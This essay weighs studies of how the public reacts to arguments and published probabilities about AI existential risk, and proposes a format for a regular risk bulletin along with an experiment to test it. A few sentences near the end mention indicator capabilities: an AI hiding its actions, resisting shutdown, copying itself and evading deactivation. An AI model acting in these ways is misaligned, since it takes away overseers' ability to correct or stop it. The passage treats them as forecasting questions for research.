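*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which AI Impacts, the group behind the big survey of AI researchers, tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read and rated one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the probability again.

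In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, more people raised their probability than lowered it. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised it, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, roughly 100 rises against 75 falls, about once in 17 tries, so it is not certain that the arguments raised people's probabilities overall.

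One of the eleven arguments was a control. It had the same introduction as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom for raising people's probability estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. People apparently responded to the announcement of an argument almost as much as to its contents. In surveys taken before and after a message, some people will change their answers whatever the message is.

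The answer format also mattered. People who chose from buttons, which included "<1%" and "1–5%", gave substantially lower probabilities than those who typed a number or moved a slider. One of the researchers suggested that the buttons made low answers seem acceptable. The list of rare events in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had a similar but far larger effect.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's probabilities, and this is the result most relevant to AI risk numbers. AI Impacts found it interesting because advocates so often point to experts' worries to justify their own. A commenter pointed out that the argument included a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. The mean starting estimate in the polls was 24% and the median was 11%, so most people were already above 5% and would have had to lower their estimates to move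 towards the experts.

If the commenter is right, publishing the median researcher's 5% as a warning could reassure more people than it alarms. But the evidence is weak. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one. If 20% of them raised their answers, that is nine people, so chance could easily reorder arguments that differ by two or three people. The commenter also doubted that the starting numbers were sincere, arguing that the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

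### An evening at Harvard

Longer exposure seems to move people more. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room, each of whom completed the same survey before and after the event.

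The survey asked for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but it overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The average, with each answer counted as the middle of its range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The people who knew least beforehand moved most:

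| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row describes only two people who changed their minds. (The survey's one complete newcomer isn't in the table.)

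This audience was very different from the public. People chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave for a nearly identical question. The study had no control audience that heard a talk on another topic, so the music control from AI Impacts is relevant here too. People who have just listened to an author may also feel some pressure to agree, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selection and the social pressure.

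The answer ranges also had labels, with "unlikely" for 5–20%. A reader of Hubinger's post who accepted a figure such as 12% would have ticked that reassuring-sounding answer.

The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for participants overall. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The increase might equally be a problem, since even a forecaster who has followed the subject for years would struggle to become more certain about it in an hour.

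### Extinction against jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, support stronger regulation of AI and want to build public demand for it.

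Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for this ranking of themes: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They take these reasons from other psychology research, so the message test is better evidence for the ranking than for the explanation.

They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion and policy even though nobody had lived through the full nuclear war it depicted. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas no such pictures exist of an AI catastrophe.

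The paper appeared in November 2025 and argued that three years of extinction warnings had brought no mass mobilization. In September 2026, Coxon's post warned of extinction without mentioning jobs or children, and drew 110 million views and a public statement from a president. This complicates the paper's argument, but attention isn't mobilization, and Jain's 6% from June is what Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted. Without a later measurement, their claim about lasting engagement stands.

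Their ranking is also less relevant to a forecaster than to a campaigner. A message that gets few people to sign a petition can still give readers an accurate idea of the risk. If forecasters chose which numbers to publish by how many people they mobilize, they would be putting the effect on the audience ahead of accuracy, as The Weather Channel did when it overstated small chances of rain.

Critics of extinction warnings worry that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025, in three experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe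 to begin with.

This is the strongest of the experiments because it was large and assigned the headlines at random. It removes one common objection to publicizing AI risk, but it measured people's concern only straight after they had read some headlines. Crowding out could still happen in newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited.

### An experiment on the number itself

None of these researchers set out to vary the risk number. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of story, Trippenbach and colleagues the theme, and AI Impacts the argument, while Kestin and Soares gave one talk to one audience. So it is still unknown whether people who read "a 10% chance" react differently from people who read "a 1% chance", or from people who read the same warning with no percentage. The last comparison is the relevant one for September 2026, when two posts, one with a number and one without,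 spread worldwide at the same time.

The studies also don't show what happens when people see a number every week, as AIRO's readers can, because each took its measurements in a single sitting. None was designed to test the effect of a forecast date either. Coxon's "two years" on the BBC may have frightened viewers more than Hubinger's percentage did, or they may have dismissed it along with other predictions of the end of the world. The polls on survival don't settle this, because pollsters asked how likely or how worrying the event was, not when people expected it.

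Such an experiment wouldn't be expensive. If 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading a warning without a number, and 30% did so after reading the same warning with "10%" in it, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Public First's 2,064 respondents would have been enough for seven groups, one that saw no number and six that each saw a different number or format.

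## Whether and how to publish AI risk numbers regularly

People are already publishing AI risk numbers without waiting for that experiment. AIRO runs every week, and people inside AI companies post estimates whenever they like. Critics say that regular publication makes guesses seem more authoritative than they are. Supporters answer that people rely on guesses about the risk anyway, so it's better to make them public.

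### Where could the probability come from?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom. On this view, a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it.

Forecasters usually explain a probability by counting past cases. Insurers price a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of similar drivers might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested counting extinct animal species, industrial revolutions or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

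A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. AI has no comparable theory, and two years after the essay, Jackson and colleagues were still listing the open questions.

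That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Their median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

A forecaster who can't give an argument for a forecast can still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor think this doesn't work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the other forecaster to reliably get a better Brier score.

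The figure of a trillion questions overstates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough. AI models could answer 800 questions in an afternoon, though someone would have to write that many unrelated questions about rare events and wait to see what happened. Even then, the winner would only have shown skill at forecasting ordinary rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe a forecast of an alien landing, would still hold.

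Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI has the burden of proof. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would increase it. That seems logically right to me, and it weakens their policy advice more than their criticism of the numbers.

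### A hunch with a percent sign

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". It sounds like a measurement, but only the speaker's reputation supports it. Averaging many hunches cancels out individual errors, though it can't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Shendruk therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that averaging doesn't help because it combines many baseless numbers into another one.

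No known study has tested whether a percentage makes a warning about AI more believable. In the road-salting game, students trusted forecasts more when they saw the odds, but those odds came from weather data. One contributor to the online discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* fears that numbers will make AI warnings less believable. The contributor argues that most people find explicit probabilities odd and will reject them along with a claim that already seems odd, whereas campaigners warned the world about climate change and nuclear war without putting specific numbers first. Some readers may believe the number too easily, while others may dismiss the whole subject because of it.

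Harford has a different complaint, which would apply even to an accurate number. A mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power in detail but never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. With a perfect p(doom), a regulator would likewise know how likely the disaster was but not what to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Harford, also objects in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people with the same number may have very different models behind it, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign.

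Forecasting can also help the people who do it. In another column, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes research by Philip Tetlock and others, which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. Nobody gets that benefit when four AI models produce a number overnight. This is a good reason to keep the human panels going, but a weak reason to hide AIRO's results.

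### A number to disagree with

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Rodriguez and Harris that politicians who debate AI risk already assume it is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big. A published set of probabilities gives them a starting point, so someone can say "I am much less concerned than the people in this report" and explain why. Karger's model is inflation forecasting, where a regular survey has asked professional forecasters since the 1960s what they expect prices, growth and unemployment to do.

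The comparison is helpful but flattering. Economists find out within months what inflation was, so they can see how wrong the survey has been.

Numbers did help in the project where 22 people debated AI risk. The worried group's estimate of the risk by 2100 was 250 times the skeptics'. But the worried group gave an 88% chance, and the skeptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. So they weren't arguing about whether powerful AI was coming. They probably wouldn't have learned this from phrases like "meaningful risk", which the two groups could have used to mean different things.

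Publishing the odds lets people decide for themselves when to act. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts*, point out that a forecaster who withholds the odds and issues a plain warning has chosen a threshold for everyone. When researchers asked German emergency managers how likely a storm must be before they would start preparing, about 30% chose a 50% chance and about 35% chose 70%, so no single warning level suits both groups. This argument is weaker for AI because most people who hear the numbers have nothing to prepare, but governments, insurers and students choosing a course do face such decisions.

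Karger concedes that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful, and that policymakers will find it hard to rely on a "black box number". Much like Karger, Narayanan and Kapoor want a clear account of the method and evidence beside each forecast, and they don't want forecasters to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an account, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' answers. The two sides therefore disagree less about publishing forecasts than about how governments should use them.

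It is probably too late to withhold the numbers. Axios notes that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that influential people in AI had been giving such estimates for years before Evan Hubinger's post. If forecasting groups stopped publishing, the public would still hear estimates from executives and worried insiders, without a definition, a time frame or anything to compare them with. But a weekly bulletin from an institute carries more weight than a post, so the institute has more reason to state how little it knows.

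### Five kinds of bulletin

A regular bulletin could take several forms. The right-hand column of the table is inference, since nobody has compared these forms for AI.

| Form | Closest findings on weather and other hazards | What would probably happen with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One headline probability | Odds improve everyday decisions, but a bare 24% reassured students who should have paid for protection | People would repeat it accurately at first, and many would take 6% to mean "no" |
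| A range, broken down by source | A range costs little trust, while open contradiction can cost more | Readers would see the uncertainty, but some would see a quarrel |
| Conditional forecasts ("if AI progresses quickly, then...") | No close equivalent | Readers could see what the risk depends on, if they noticed the "if" |
| Near-term indicators with a published score | People judge forecasters by the record they see | Readers could check something, though not the long-range number |
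| Scenarios without numbers | People read vague words very differently, but specific stories about damage make them less fatalistic | Good for discussing what to prevent, poor for showing how likely it is |

For AI timelines, the headline could be a date. The post *AI risk timelines* proposes leading with the year by which the chance reaches 10%, because people would prepare for an alien spacecraft if astronomers gave it a 10% chance of being real. In the invented timeline from earlier, that year would be 2028, whereas the median was 2032. The earlier date suits anyone whose cost-loss threshold is about 10%, but a student choosing a degree may need the median. A commenter objected that the post had misunderstood which kind of AI its forecasts were about, so changing the date wouldn't have cleared up the usual confusion about which event is being forecast.

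Conditional forecasts come closest to what Harford and Yudkowsky want. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can check whether AI has passed that test without waiting for an epidemic.

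But people can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. If forecasters say that catastrophe is more likely if governments pass emergency AI laws, readers may conclude that the laws are dangerous, when the forecasters may only mean that governments tend to pass such laws after something frightening has happened. AI models may also be poor at conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there are now testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

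Near-term indicators have a great advantage: forecasts of them can be scored. AIRO already forecasts smaller AI disasters, and Harford thinks these might well reveal something about larger ones. It is harder to find indicators that bear on catastrophe. Axios lists abilities AI would need before it could threaten humanity, such as hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. One such question mattered to both sides in Karger's project: whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The skeptics put the chance at only about 1%, but said that if it happened they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

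Publishing forecasters' accuracy scores may not show the public whom to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. That record could be a reason to trust both groups or neither, but it doesn't help the public choose between the experts' 3% risk of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

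Scores also need explaining. ForecastBench, the Institute's forecasting test, gives the typical superforecaster 68.9 out of 100 and the best specialized AI systems 68.8. Harford explains that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and someone who gives 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that doesn't scores 68.9. So the best forecasters are still closer to the score for answering 50% every time than to a perfect score. In Brier's terms, their score is about 0.097. The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions, two years apart, and the Institute adjusts for difficulty with a statistical method that it says grows less reliable over time.

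In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answered the same questions, and the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. A year earlier, it was 20 points.

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record than forecasts of most other things. Alexander mentions that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. If a bulletin reported only a general forecasting score, readers would not see that forecasts are weaker on AI, the area that matters here.

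Scenarios are the best answer to Harford's complaint, and they can include numbers without giving a probability. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the worst AI risks. An insurer can estimate what an attack would cost without knowing how likely it is.

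A headline number, a range and a scenario work best together. The number looks too certain without a range, and readers can't tell how likely a scenario is unless it comes with a probability.

### AIRO's headline, rewritten

In its launch post, the Forecasting Research Institute led with a 0.47% chance by 2030, and 6% by 2050, that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. This is already better than most published numbers, because it gives an event and two deadlines. Here is the same forecast as a fuller bulletin:

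> **AI catastrophe outlook, September 10, 2026.** Four AI models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, estimate a 6% chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, by the end of 2050, and a 94% chance that it won't. Up to the end of 2030, the chance is 0.47%, or about 1 in 200. These percentages are chances, not shares of experts or of people killed. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and a panel of human experts gave 2% in May and June. This is the first edition, so there is no earlier estimate to compare. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet. Specialized AI systems match the best human forecasters on questions with known answers, but general models like these four have trailed them. The four models also forecast that the top score on an index of AI ability will be 176 on March 10, 2027, and this bulletin will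 print the real score then. The estimates are meant for comparing AI with other dangers and deciding how much governments should do about each. The same models estimate an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2050.

Journalists will mostly copy the opening sentence, so it has to contain the event, the deadline and the source.

The line about the past record corrects a common impression. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system, from a group called Cassi, that breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' answers. AIRO's models do their own research, but they aren't that system. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialized ones.

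Readers need the line about changes soon after the first edition, though it may look like a formality there. Harford's column, published in October, gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. Readers who remembered 6% couldn't tell whether the models had lowered their forecast or the column had misreported it. In an invented second edition, the line might read: "Up from 6% to 6.5%. A newer model replaced an older one, and the other three didn't change their forecasts." The figure could also change because of news about AI or simply because time had passed, and readers should react differently to each reason.

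Some parts of the bulletin have experiments behind them and others are guesses:

| Part | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Event, and "not shares of experts" | Weak: explanations of rain percentages helped only slightly |
| Deadline | Weak: one small study of "in" and "within", none of "by the end of" |
| Source | None for forecasts by AI models |
| Range | Good for single sources, which lose little trust; untested for four AI models beside a human panel |
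| Chance that it won't happen | Some: students made fewer mistakes about rain, but one key group had 33 people |
| Change, with its reason | Indirect: people see a trend in two numbers, but nobody has tested whether a reason stops them |
| Past record | Indirect: students trusted accurate forecasts more, but they saw the outcomes themselves |
| What the number is for | None |

### Testing the bulletin

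Researchers could recruit 3,000 adults who resemble the national population, split them at random into five groups of 600, and email each group once a week for eight weeks:

1. a rain outlook, with nothing about AI
2. a warning about AI catastrophe in words only
3. AIRO's headline in its launch form
4. the full bulletin, led by AIRO's current number for 2050
5. the full bulletin, led by the expert panel's 2%

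The numbers in groups 4 and 5 are both real forecasts of nearly the same event by the same year, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. The panel's number wouldn't change from week to week, so the first week gives the fairest comparison between the two groups.

Researchers should choose measures that test the arguments. To check understanding, they could ask people whether the forecast means that AI is certain to kill anyone, and whether the percentage is a share of experts. To test Shendruk's worry about false authority, they could ask how much data people think lies behind the number. People who see the bulletin should give a lower estimate than people who see the launch headline. To test Harford's worry, researchers could ask people to write one question about AI for a politician, then count how many ask about causes and remedies and how many ask only about the odds.

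Researchers should also measure what people do, because Fundel and colleagues found that users' stated preferences didn't always match their behavior. Each participant could receive $5 to keep or to divide between charities that work on AI safety, pandemics and other dangers. Researchers could check how many people still open the email in week eight to see whether they had tired of it. Separate ratings of honesty and competence would show how trust had changed.

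The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect. If 52% of people understood the headline and 64% understood the bulletin, a gap like the one Joslyn found with rain, about 260 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Starting with 600 in each group would leave enough people even if more than half dropped out. Differences in worry between the 2% and 6% groups may well be smaller and harder to detect.

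The researchers should commit in advance to criteria for success. The bulletin works if its readers understand the forecast better than readers of the launch headline do, trust its publisher no less after eight weeks, and respond more strongly to 6% than to 2%. If people respond the same way to both numbers, and the warning in words leads to the same donations and better questions, the percentage adds nothing for the public. The Institute would then do better to send it to specialists and give everyone else the scenarios.
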